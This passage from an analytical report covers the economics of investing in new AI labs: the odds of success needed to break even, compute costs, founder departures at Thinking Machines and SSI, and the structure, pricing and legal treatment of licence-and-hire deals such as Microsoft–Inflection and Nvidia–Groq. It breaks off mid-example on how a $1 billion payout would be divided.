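32*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 = 1

Investors then need a chance of about 2.5%.

They also have to wait. Over five years, $1.47 billion on a $1 billion investment is a return of about 8% a year, which is below the long-run average of the US stock market. Investors who want more than their money back need much better odds:

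| Return wanted | Chance needed if a buyer exists | Chance needed without a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Money back | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% a year for five years | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| 15% a year for five years | 4.7% | 5.7% |

So the 3% bet that looked attractive at first does not earn even 10% a year. The possibility of a rescue deal lowers the required chance by one percentage point in every row. That matters a lot to an investor who only wants their money back, but less to one who wants 15% a year.

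Investors who spread their money over several labs still face a large risk of loss. If a fund made ten of these bets and their outcomes were independent, it would have a 26% chance of at least one large success. In the other 74% of cases, it would get back an average of 53 cents on the dollar.

Nobody can tell whether a lab that has released nothing has a 1.5% or a 5% chance of success, so whether the investment makes sense depends on how sound the premises are.

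### Reaching the frontier from a standing start

Radical Ventures calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs". Both started from nothing and now have annualised revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. They show that a new team could reach that scale, but estimating the odds would require counting the teams that tried and failed. Radical itself names two, the coding-AI companies Magic and Poolside, and says the frontier labs' own coding tools overtook them.

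Starting a frontier lab also cost much less then. By Radical's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic now spends nearly twice that on compute and infrastructure in a quarter.

Poolside already had products, but like pre-product labs it needed large sums at short notice. In late 2025 it was raising $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Dataconomy, a technology news site, reported, citing Bloomberg, that investors had committed more than $1 billion, about $700 million of it from existing shareholders. Nvidia would invest $500 million, and up to $1 billion if Poolside raised the rest.

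Poolside had six weeks to close a funding round to pay for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips due to start running in January. "We didn't close it in time, and we lost the cluster," it told investors in a letter quoted by the AI newsletter Latent Space. More than half the round was in place, but Nvidia's extra money depended on other investors investing first. Such a condition protects the investor who sets it but makes the round more likely to collapse.

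Poolside wrote in the letter that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s would have been enough to build a model that rivalled the current frontier. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026) reports that Poolside thought a lab would need a cluster far more than ten times larger for the following year's frontier. At roughly 12,600 chips per $1 billion, the smaller cluster would cost $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, and one ten times larger $8 billion to $16 billion. Poolside was explaining to its investors why it had left the race, so it had a reason to stress how expensive the race had become. Unlike a new lab, it had also already paid for three and a half years of research.

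A first round of $1 billion therefore gives a lab the chance to raise more. If a lab needs four more rounds and has an 80% chance of closing each one, it has only a 41% chance of closing all four. Even leading labs can struggle to raise later rounds. In December, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI was struggling to close a round even after cutting the amount and valuation it sought. In August, according to The Next Web, Nvidia had halved a $250 billion commitment to OpenAI.

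Investors can answer that money matters less than it appears to. Kahn and Goldman (2026) point out in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that young Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built models that compete with the leaders'. Many neolabs also aim to avoid the spending race. Flapping Airplanes raised its $1 billion to train AI with less data and compute, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). If such a method works, a lab could reach the frontier without matching the incumbents' budgets. But it would stay there only if the incumbents were slow to copy the method, because they have far more chips to run it on.

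### How scarce the researchers are

The pay that large firms offer suggests that top AI researchers are scarce. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a package worth $1.5 billion, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. Meta disputed press descriptions of the offer. If the figure is roughly right, Meta offered one researcher about three-quarters of what the whole lab had raised in its first round. A small team can also be enough to build a model. Poolside's chief executive, Eiso Kant, said that fewer than 70 people had built its model.

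Even if good researchers are scarce, hiring them may not give a lab a lasting advantage, because their ideas spread. Researchers publish papers, talk to friends and change jobs. California, where many of these labs are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher can't legally take code or trade secrets to a new employer, but can take a good sense of which experiments are worth running and which have already failed. This helps new labs when they recruit from incumbents, but hurts them when incumbents recruit their staff back. Competitors can also copy a released model's abilities by training on its outputs. Radical Ventures lists this technique, called distillation, among the main risks to neolabs.

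The founders' own careers provide some evidence against scarcity. Radical counts more than 40 neolab founders who came from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. DeepMind lost all of these people, yet Kahn and Goldman still ranked it among the three leading labs in January 2026. It had thousands of other staff and Google's chips, so a small lab might not survive similar losses. But DeepMind's place at the frontier probably doesn't depend on a few particular people.

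AI may also take over much of the research, and Discovery Loop and Mirendil are both betting that it will. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the company in July 2026 and rejoined OpenAI within days to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*).

If AI agents become good researchers, a lab with ten times the compute can run roughly ten times as many of them, and the advantage shifts from labs with the best people to labs with the most chips. Mirendil's cheap model, which one researcher trained with the help of agents, can be used to argue for or against investing in a small lab. It suggests that a tiny team can now do what once took a large one, but if so, many other tiny teams can do it too, and investors have less reason to pay billions for this one. The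 case for paying billions for a small team is strongest if agents do most of the work but still need people to choose the problems, and few people choose well.

### Whether the team stays together

At least four of Thinking Machines' six co-founders have left, and SSI has lost one of its three.

| Person | Role at the lab | Left | Went to | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Gross | Co-founder, SSI | June 2025 | Meta | – |
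| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder, Thinking Machines | October 2025 | Meta | Leaving Meta, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | Co-founder and technology chief, Thinking Machines | January 2026 | OpenAI | – |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder, Thinking Machines | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Sam Schoenholz | Founding team, Thinking Machines | January 2026 | OpenAI | – |
| Lilian Weng | Co-founder, Thinking Machines | July 2026 | OpenAI | – |

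*Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (智东西, 2026) gives the date of Gross's exit. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) and *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) report the later moves.

The January departures began as a dispute over who ran the lab's research. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz told Murati they were unhappy with the company's direction and asked her to give Zoph the final say on technical decisions, according to Contrary Research. They were already talking to OpenAI and Meta. Murati fired Zoph, for reasons the two sides dispute. Metz and Schoenholz resigned by Slack message while Murati was still telling the staff about the firing, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Because Murati reportedly controls the board, the three could not have appealed to the other directors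 and had little choice but to accept her decision or leave.

Money seems to have mattered too. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. Labs with $1 billion or $2 billion can't match the cash Meta, Google or OpenAI will pay to many people at once. They can offer shares, but at a $12 billion valuation Thinking Machines would have had to give Tulloch 12.5% of the company to match a $1.5 billion package. Those shares would also have been much harder to sell than Meta's. Employees of a young lab may wait years for the company to be sold or listed, while Google and Meta sometimes let researchers turn their shares into cash within months.

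Vesting does little to stop a rival with that much money, because a large enough offer makes up for the lost shares. Tulloch left within a year of the lab's founding, and on the usual schedule he would have forfeited every share. Kahn and Goldman also mention chip shortages and uncertainty about products as possible reasons for leaving, although their source said that Thinking Machines had recently settled questions about its direction.

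The lab carried on without them. At the time of the January departures, it wasn't training a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that frontier labs sell, according to Sources' *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*. Six months later it released Inkling. SSI also raised far more after Gross left than before. Labs can evidently survive losing founders, which is reassuring for investors but weakens the case for having paid so much for those founders.

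### Who would buy the team

Poolside gives investors some reason to hope that a larger company will rescue a struggling lab. It failed to raise the money it needed and stopped trying to build frontier models. Nvidia then agreed in August 2026 to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Poolside's model-building software and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. Poolside intends to pass the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027. Mark Zuckerberg also approached Murati in 2025 about buying Thinking Machines, according to Sources, but the talks did not get far.

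Radical Ventures treats a deal of this kind as its base case but warns that the number of natural buyers is small and shrinking, because most of the large cloud companies have already partnered with a lab. It also expects regulators to look more closely at deals in which the buyer hires a team without buying the company. Some of these deals may pay investors little or nothing, because a licence combined with job offers may not trigger their liquidation preference.

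A buyer can also hire people one at a time instead of making a deal with the lab. OpenAI and Meta have hired at least four of Thinking Machines' co-founders this way, and there is no public sign that the lab's investors received anything in return. A failing lab's best researchers may already have left by the time it needs a buyer, so rescue deals are least available to labs whose teams are breaking up. Metz's departure from OpenAI after about seven months and Tulloch's from Meta after less than a year should also make buyers more careful.

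High valuations and large rounds make a rescue harder. By Rojas's count, SSI has raised $8 billion, and few companies could pay that much for a research team. Labs may also fail at the same time, for example if investors lose interest in AI or an incumbent solves the problem several of them are working on. Buyers could then choose among many teams and offer less. If the chance of a rescue in the earlier example fell from 40% to 20%, investors would need a 2% chance of the large success to break even, up from 1.5%.

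### Rounds that failed or shrank in 2026

As of early December 2026, none of the nine labs discussed earlier is known to have shut down or announced a round at a lower valuation. This is weaker evidence of success than it sounds, because labs seldom mention rounds that investors refuse, and most of these labs raised their money within the past 18 months and haven't had time to spend it all.

Thinking Machines came closest to a visible setback. Before the January departures, Murati had been trying to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion. The Decoder reported that the departures could put the round at risk, and no such round followed in the next ten months. By September, a valuation of $40 billion or more was under discussion, which was below the original target but still more than three times the lab's 2025 valuation. Dina reports that Accel, an investor since the lab's first round,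 was in talks to lead. With Nvidia as the other main backer, companies that already had ties to the lab would largely set the price.

SSI's valuation may have fallen without anyone announcing it. Reports put the lab's valuation at $32 billion in April 2025 and again after Nvidia's investment in July 2026. If the second figure includes about $5 billion of new money, investors valued the existing company at about $27 billion, a fall of about 16%. If it excludes the new money, the valuation did not change. SSI and Nvidia disclosed no terms, so reporters may simply have repeated the 2025 figure.

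Some lower valuations have little to do with failed research. Groq, which designs AI chips, raised $350 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half what it was a year earlier, according to Wong (2026), in *Groq Valuation Halves To $3.5bn In $350m Funding Round*. Between the two rounds, Nvidia paid roughly $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its founder. Groq was worth less because the Nvidia deal had taken away much of what investors had valued.

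New labs could still raise first rounds easily at the end of the year. Flapping Airplanes, Mirendil and Discovery Loop each raised at least $1 billion between October and December, while OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion. Many more investors can put together $1 billion than $20 billion, and a young lab has no sales figures to disappoint them. Raising money gets harder later, when a lab needs several times as much and investors expect results.

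### What drug trials provide and AI labs lack

Drug trials give biotechnology investors far better information about the odds of success. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group, found that between 2011 and 2020, 52% of drug programmes passed phase 1 trials, 28.9% of those passed phase 2, and 57.8% of those passed phase 3. Regulators approved 90.6% of the resulting applications. Multiplying these rates gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering phase 1 will reach the market.

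An investor can turn those rates into a price. Suppose a drug would be worth $3 billion once approved. Leaving out the cost of the trials and the years of waiting, its expected value rises with each success:

| Stage reached | Chance of approval | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Before phase 1 | 7.9% | $0.24 billion |
| Passed phase 1 | 15.1% | $0.45 billion |
| Passed phase 2 | 52.4% | $1.57 billion |
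| Passed phase 3 | 90.6% | $2.72 billion |

Averages can mislead about a particular drug, but they give buyer and seller a common starting point. Investors can also estimate the $3 billion from the number of patients and the prices of similar treatments. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate what a lab that reaches superintelligence would be worth, or how often such attempts succeed.

Trials also let investors stop early. In the lab example, suppose a $200 million experiment could screen out half of the labs that will never reach the frontier and none of those that will. Investors pay $200 million first, and the other $800 million only if the lab passes. On average they would spend $612 million and receive about $1.27 billion, or $2.07 for each dollar instead of $1.47. In practice, a lab that passed would ask for a higher price, so its founders would take some of this gain.

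An AI lab can produce some evidence of this kind by training small models of several sizes with both its own method and a standard one, then comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same accuracy. If the new method needs a third as much at every size, it may well keep that advantage in a much larger model, but if the advantage shrinks from threefold to almost nothing as the models grow, it probably won't. These tests cost far less than a frontier training run, but they can't settle the matter when a lab claims that its idea only works at large scale. Investors then have to pay for the large run or take the founders' word for it.

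Claims about efficiency are easier to check. According to Rojas, Flapping Airplanes is working on a "megakernel", a single program that runs several kinds of work on a chip at once so that the chip spends less time idle. An investor can run it on rented chips and time it. Asher Spector, a co-founder, argues that even a 10% improvement on every chip would be worth a great deal because companies are spending so much on infrastructure. A lab with this kind of result could be valuable without reaching the frontier.

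SSI relies on private demonstrations, and Nvidia's review of its confidential research is the closest thing to a trial result. Nvidia's engineers are well qualified to judge that research, but other investors know only that Nvidia invested afterwards, and it may have done so partly to sell chips.

Early sales are useful evidence, but they don't always help investors judge whether a lab can build a leading model. Tinker's sales, for example, show that Thinking Machines can build a tool people want, but they are a poor guide to whether it can train a model that beats OpenAI's.

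## Licence-and-hire deals and how their contracts work

A lab that cannot raise its next round may still have a team that a larger company wants. Since 2024, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have hired such teams without buying the companies that employed them.

### What counts as a licence-and-hire deal

A licence-and-hire deal is a set of agreements in which a firm licenses a start-up's technology and, with the start-up's consent, hires its founders or the core of its technical team. The start-up remains a separate company with its own shareholders, and the firm does not buy control of it. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, calls such a deal a "pracquisition" because it is "practically an acquisition". Other writers call it a reverse acquihire or a HALO, short for "hire and license out".

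| Arrangement | What the larger firm gets | What happens to the start-up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The whole company, with its debts and contracts | The buyer owns it | Meta and Conductor, 2026 |
| Acquihire | The whole company, mainly for its staff | The buyer owns it and often closes its product | Common for small start-ups in the 2010s |
| Licence-and-hire deal | A licence and chosen staff | It stays independent and receives a fee | Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 |
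| Individual poaching | One or a few people | It stays independent and receives nothing | Meta and Andrew Tulloch, 2025 |
| Minority investment | Shares, but not control | It stays independent and keeps its staff | Nvidia and SSI, 2026 |

Large firms still buy AI start-ups outright. *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026) reports one such purchase in November, for a Meta division that has also hired several teams without buying their employers.

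The press often calls licence-and-hire deals "acquihires", but an acquihire is legally an ordinary acquisition, in which the buyer takes over the whole company to get its engineers. Hutchinson draws on a 2013 paper by the legal scholars John Coyle and Gregg Polsky, who asked why buyers did this when they could have hired the engineers directly. They found that founders gained more prestige from selling a company than from quitting it, and wanted their investors to receive a fair payment. Engineers could also pay less tax on money they received for shares than on salary. In a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up still gets a fee, but the hiring firm chooses which employees to take and does not buy any shares.

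### The five parts of the Inflection deal

Microsoft's deal with Inflection is the best documented, because the CMA published its decision. The public version leaves out the sums and some of the terms, but describes the contracts in enough detail to show how they fit together. Microsoft and Inflection signed a letter of intent on March 1, 2024, and announced the deal on March 19.

In return for a payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft for approaching and hiring Inflection's staff. All the other agreements were conditional on this one, so Microsoft would not make any job offers or sign a licence until it had the waiver.

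Getting the waiver before the team moved protected Microsoft. Directors owe their company a duty of loyalty, and start-up employees often promise not to recruit colleagues for another firm. An unhappy investor might therefore have argued that Microsoft had encouraged Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, to strip the company of its staff. Without a waiver, that investor could have waited until the team had moved and then sued for much of what Inflection had been worth. The timing also gave Inflection's shareholders some bargaining power, because they could still refuse while the team was in place.

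Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees, and almost all accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new division for consumer products, and Karén Simonyan, another co-founder, became its chief scientist. Everyone who moved resigned from Inflection and signed a new contract with Microsoft.

These job offers brought Microsoft most of what it wanted. The CMA found that AI models and chatbots quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing them, so a licence without the team would soon have lost its value. No offer depended on how many other people accepted, so under the offers alone, Microsoft could have paid for the licence and hired only a handful of engineers. The two companies made some further commitment to keep the team together, but the CMA removed its terms from the public version.

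Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement, including everything relevant to developing models and chatbots. Inflection still owned its technology and its chatbot, Pi, and could license them to anyone else.

Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. Know-how is hard to separate from trade secrets when a whole team moves and builds something similar. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company, shares worth about $245 million to settle a lawsuit over trade secrets that Waymo said an Uber engineer had taken.

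Hutchinson gives another reason for including a licence. Directors who let another firm hire their whole team for nothing would risk being sued by their own investors. A licence fee gives the start-up something in return, and the directors can defend the licence as an ordinary sale of technology rights. This may explain why firms will pay far more for a licence than the technology seems worth to them.

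A non-exclusive licence is enough for either purpose. Microsoft needed permission to use Inflection's technology but had little reason to pay extra to keep others from using it, since few companies could do much with the code once the people who wrote it had left. An exclusive licence would also have looked more like the purchase of an asset, which competition authorities can review.

Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money under a line of credit. It then raised the credit limit and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend what it borrowed.

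Inflection had lost nearly all its staff and still had to run a free chatbot, so it could have run out of money if its investors took the licence fee. A quick bankruptcy would have been awkward for Microsoft too, because a US bankruptcy trustee can try to reverse deals in which an insolvent company gave up something valuable for too little. A lender in Microsoft's position therefore had a clear interest in keeping Inflection out of bankruptcy, though the CMA does not give this as Microsoft's reason for lending. Inflection would have to repay anything it borrowed, so the credit line was worth less to it than the same amount in fees.

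Under a transition services agreement, Microsoft promised to make some of the employees it had hired from Inflection available to the start-up for a limited period, to give engineering and technical support. The people who knew how to run Inflection's systems had just left, and without their help new staff might have struggled to keep Pi online or offer Inflection's model to business customers. Companies often sign such agreements when they sell a division, but usually the seller helps the buyer. Here the help went the other way, because Microsoft had hired so much of Inflection's team.

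Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters, though the CMA redacted most of the details. Before the deal, Inflection had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on what it described as one of the world's largest clusters.

### What the $650 million paid for

Press reports put the price at about $650 million. According to Hutchinson, $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. The licence therefore accounts for 95% of the reported price, though Microsoft explains it mainly as a way to let the hired staff work freely.

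This breakdown excludes the enlarged credit line, which the CMA includes in its total for the deal. It also excludes the pay packages Microsoft agreed with the people it hired, which were separate from the licence fee paid to Inflection. The full cost to Microsoft was therefore higher than $650 million, perhaps much higher.

Most of the prices below have the same problem. Some reports give only the licence fee, while others may include pay or shares, so the figures are useful as a rough guide to the size of each deal but not for ranking them.

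### How the pattern changed in 2024 and 2025

Amazon made two deals in the summer of 2024 and hired a smaller share of each team. In June it licensed technology from Adept, which was building AI agents, and hired its co-founders and much of its engineering team. In August it made a similar deal with Covariant, which developed AI for warehouse robots. *The Acqui-Hire Map* (2026), a list of such deals by the jobs site FastAIJobs, says that Amazon hired 66% of Adept's staff, and the founders and 25% of the staff at Covariant. It lists the prices as about $25 million plus hiring bonuses for Adept and about $400 million for Covariant.

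These figures may be inaccurate. In the same list, Microsoft hired about 70% of Inflection's staff, but the CMA, which had Microsoft's own figures, found that almost all of the staff moved. The $25 million fee listed for Adept also looks too low, because Hutchinson reports that Adept's investors recovered the $414 million they had put in. Either Amazon paid much more or Adept still had most of its investors' money.

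Google made a much larger deal in August 2024, when it paid $2.7 billion to Character.AI, a chatbot company. It took a non-exclusive licence and hired the co-founders, including Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher, and several other employees. Google also invested in the company directly. Hutchinson cites a Wall Street Journal report in which people who worked on AI at Google said they didn't know what Google would do with the licensed technology. If that was generally true inside Google, the company paid the $2.7 billion mainly to get Shazeer and his colleagues back.

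In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies, for more than $14 billion. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. These terms appear in a letter that members of the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to the US competition authorities in February. The price implies a value of about $29 billion for the whole company. Hutchinson counts the deal as a pracquisition and considers it friendlier to Scale's other investors, because Meta also gains if Scale does well. Reports of the deal mention no licence, so under the definition used here it is a minority investment combined with hiring.

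A month later, Google signed a $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf, the maker of an AI coding assistant. According to the Senate letter, Google took a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, the co-founder Douglas Chen and members of the research and development team. OpenAI had been preparing to buy the whole company, and Windsurf's employees had been expecting such a sale. Eulerpool's *Big Tech's "Reverse Acquihires" Threaten to Undermine Silicon Valley's Innovation Model* attributes the failure of that sale to Google's offer, but press reports at the time said that OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate had already expired, so Google may have stepped in only after the sale collapsed.

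Nvidia first used this structure in September 2025 with Enfabrica, a chip start-up in which it already held shares. It agreed to spend more than $900 million in cash and stock to license Enfabrica's technology for connecting chips and to hire its chief executive, Rochan Sankar, and other key employees. Outsiders don't know how the money was divided between the licence fee and pay for the new employees.

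### What Nvidia paid for Groq

Nvidia's next deal, in December 2025, was far larger. It took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, whose chips run trained AI models, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Nvidia dominates the market for chips that train models but faces more competition in the market for chips that run them, according to a Reuters report in the Oman Observer.

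Most press reports gave the price as $20 billion, and the Senate letter repeats that figure. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts it at $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion payable within a year. The second payment includes some interest, so the deal was worth about $16.9 billion at the time. The $17 billion figure is more reliable because it comes from an audited filing rather than early press reports.

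The missing $3 billion might be pay. Under US accounting rules, money that people receive only if they keep working for the buyer counts as pay, not as part of the purchase price. The early reports may have included such payments, or they may have been wrong. Nvidia's filing does not show which is the case.

In its accounts, Nvidia valued Groq's technology at $2.5 billion, based on an estimate of what it would cost to recreate. Nvidia paid nearly seven times that amount in total, and recorded the other $14.4 billion as goodwill, the accounting term for whatever a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. It attributes this goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology.

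Goodwill is what remains of the price after the other assets are valued, so it would also include any amount by which Nvidia overpaid. Even so, the name a contract gives to a payment is a poor guide to what the payer wanted. The licence makes up 95% of the reported price in the Inflection deal, while Nvidia assigned only 15% of the Groq price to existing technology.

Companies may record goodwill only when they acquire a business, so Nvidia's accountants evidently treated the Groq deal as the acquisition of a business, even though, according to the same filing, Nvidia bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts. Competition law uses its own tests for what counts as an acquisition.

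### The deals of 2026

Two smaller deals came in the first half of 2026. In March, Meta hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a start-up that helped people create their own AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reports that Dreamer's backers would get their money back, but Meta did not disclose the terms. Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind agreed in May to pay Contextual AI roughly $100 million for a licence and to hire more than 20 of its researchers, including the chief executive, Douwe Kiela.

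Nvidia's $6 billion deal with Poolside in August was the largest of the year. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1 billion in the company at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. The investment would give Nvidia 7.7% of Poolside, in addition to any shares it already held.

Poolside's three founders stayed, which is unusual because most earlier deals began with hiring the founders. But the 109 employees who received offers made up most of the technical team. A month earlier, Poolside's chief executive had said that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers had worked on its model. Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". Both claims are strictly correct because Nvidia did not buy the company, but the second is probably surprising given how many employees received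 offers.

Nvidia's fee to Poolside works out at $55 million for each person who received an offer, while Google paid less than $5 million per researcher in the Contextual deal. Either Nvidia valued Poolside's people much more highly or it also wanted the software. Nvidia trains its own open models, Nemotron, and could use Poolside's system to build them. Amir Efrati, a journalist at The Information, wrote that it wasn't clear why Nvidia was paying so much, and Nvidia has not explained.

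| Date | Firm and start-up | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | About $650m | Almost all staff |
| Jun 2024 | Amazon, Adept | About $25m plus bonuses, probably incomplete | Co-founders; about 66% of staff |
| Aug 2024 | Google, Character.AI | $2.7bn | Co-founders and several others |
| Aug 2024 | Amazon, Covariant | About $400m | Founders and about 25% of staff |
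| Jun 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | Over $14bn for 49% of the shares | Chief executive and other top staff |
| Jul 2025 | Google, Windsurf | $2.4bn | Chief executive, a co-founder, researchers |
| Sep 2025 | Nvidia, Enfabrica | Over $900m | Chief executive and key staff |
| Dec 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | $17bn | Founder, president and others |
| Mar 2026 | Meta, Dreamer | Undisclosed | Founders and team |
| May 2026 | Google, Contextual AI | About $100m | Chief executive; over 20 researchers in all |
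| Aug 2026 | Nvidia, Poolside | $6bn, plus $1bn for shares | Offers to 109 staff; founders stayed |

Excluding Scale AI and Nvidia's investment in Poolside's shares, the payments in the table total about $30 billion. Software companies first used this structure to hire AI researchers, but most of the money now comes from the profits of one chip maker, Nvidia, which accounts for about $24 billion of the total.

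### Why the parties choose this form

Speed is the most obvious advantage. In the United States, a company planning an acquisition worth more than roughly $130 million must generally notify the competition authorities and wait, usually for 30 days. An investigation can make the wait much longer, and significant ones now take nearly a year on average, according to research Hutchinson cites. Microsoft and Inflection went from a letter of intent to an announcement in 18 days.

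A long merger review is especially harmful when the buyer mainly wants the staff. Until the authorities clear the purchase, the buyer cannot take charge of the team, and rivals can make its members better offers. If 3% of the team left each month, 31% would be gone after a year.

The two sides also avoid negotiating over what happens if the authorities object. Merger contracts have to settle how hard the buyer must fight for approval, when either side may withdraw and who pays if the deal fails. In Hutchinson's example, Penguin Random House agreed in 2020 to buy a rival publisher, Simon & Schuster, for $2.2 billion. A court blocked the purchase nearly two years later, and Penguin had to pay a $200 million break-up fee. A failed purchase could harm an AI start-up more than a publisher, because the start-up's technology would have aged during the wait.

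A licence also lets the hiring firm leave behind the parts of a start-up it does not want, whereas buying all the shares would mean taking on the start-up's debts, leases, customer contracts and lawsuits. Nvidia took none of Groq's existing products, and it left Poolside with a related company that was building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas. A buyer can also avoid unwanted liabilities by purchasing only selected assets, but that still counts as an acquisition under competition law, and a start-up normally needs its shareholders' approval to sell substantially all its assets.

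The hiring firm can also choose which staff to take. In an acquisition it would have to keep everyone or pay for redundancies. In Britain and some other countries, employees of a business that changes hands move to the new owner automatically, on their existing terms. Microsoft stressed to the CMA that this had not happened at Inflection, where each employee made an individual choice. The hiring firm can also set new vesting schedules in the new contracts, which gives people a reason to stay.

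Tax may also matter, because Nvidia can deduct the goodwill from the Groq deal from its taxable income, which a buyer of shares normally can't do. At the US federal rate of 21%, deducting $14.4 billion would save about $3 billion over 15 years. Other taxes may offset some of this saving, because the start-up owes tax on a licence fee and its shareholders may owe more when it pays the money out.

Start-ups have their own reasons to agree to these deals. According to the CMA, Inflection's deal with Microsoft let its team keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's resources, while the remaining company turned to business customers. Poolside told its investors that it lacked data-centre space as well as money, so even a successful funding round might not have been enough. Founders and employees may also do better with new jobs and a licence deal than with a sale in which investors get paid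 first.

In exchange, the hiring firm gives up much of the control it would get from an acquisition. A rival can license the same technology or buy what is left of the company. Inflection's licence covered only technology that existed when the parties signed, so Microsoft had no automatic right to later improvements. The new employees can leave after either kind of deal, but if they do, the hiring firm is left with less than an acquirer would have.

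Microsoft gave the CMA a different explanation for not buying Inflection. It said an outright purchase was not an option because combining the two businesses would have brought no significant gains. Microsoft already had a chatbot, Copilot, and said it had no interest in a second one, in Pi's users or in another trademark.

This is believable, since Pi had few users and earned little, but it only explains why Microsoft didn't want Pi. Microsoft could have bought Inflection, kept the team and closed the chatbot, as buyers in ordinary acquihires often do. Microsoft also made the statement while arguing that the CMA had no power to review the deal, so it had an interest in playing down how much of Inflection it had acquired. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported its stated reasons "to an extent", but that some pointed to additional motives, which the public version leaves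 out.

Critics believe the main purpose of these deals is to avoid merger review. The senators who wrote to the competition authorities called them de facto mergers, and *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an official inquiry into whether Nvidia sought to avoid review. Lawyers who advise on such deals also mention this as an attraction. The law firm Mintz's briefing, *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, describes them as a way to secure scarce talent, often without triggering formal review.

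The buyers' identities fit this explanation. Hutchinson points out that the five firms in the table are among the world's seven largest listed companies, and so face closer scrutiny than most. But they also have the most money to spend on researchers, so they would probably dominate any list of expensive AI deals.

The Contextual deal is harder to explain this way. It was worth roughly $100 million, and an outright purchase at that price would have fallen below the usual US threshold for notification, but Google still chose a licence and job offers. Buying the whole company might have cost enough to exceed the threshold. If the price would have been similar, though, Google must have had other reasons, such as not wanting Contextual's products or the rest of its staff.

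## Who gets paid, and what becomes of the company left behind

When one company buys another, the seller's charter sets out how its shareholders divide the price. The charter often has no clear rule for dividing a licence fee, so after a licence-and-hire deal the shareholders have to negotiate.

### Why the preference may not apply

Most US start-ups use much the same charter. The usual template is the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade group. In *Standardization and Innovation in Venture Capital Contracting*, Bartlett (2023) examined nearly 5,000 charters from Series A rounds and found that almost 85% of those from 2022 followed the template, up from less than 3% in 2004.

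Investors can claim their liquidation preference when the company closes or has a "deemed liquidation event". In the template's September 2023 text, this normally means a merger in which the existing shareholders lose their majority, or a "sale, lease, transfer, exclusive license or other disposition" of substantially all the company's assets. Non-exclusive licences aren't listed, though investors could argue that one is an "other disposition", particularly if the whole team leaves at the same time. But the company still owns its technology and can license it again, and its employees were never assets it owned. Delaware courts also tend to read preferred shareholders' special rights narrowly.

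An exclusive licence of substantially all the technology would have given investors a clear way to get their money. Under an optional clause in the NVCA charter template, if the company did not dissolve within 90 days, a set majority of preferred shareholders could make it buy back their shares on day 150. NVCA revised the template in October 2025, and lawyers adapt it for each company, so a particular charter may be worded differently.

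The company can still pay out a licence fee as a dividend. In the template's simplest version, preferred shareholders share dividends as if they had converted to common shares, so they have no automatic right to get their money back first. However, the company can't pay a dividend without the consent of a set proportion of them, so they can block any payout that doesn't give them, say, the first $200 million.

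### Dividing $1 billion

Suppose investors put $200 million into a start-up for 30% of it. The founders hold 40%, all vested, and the staff hold options on the other 30%, half of which have vested. A large firm is willing to spend $1 billion.

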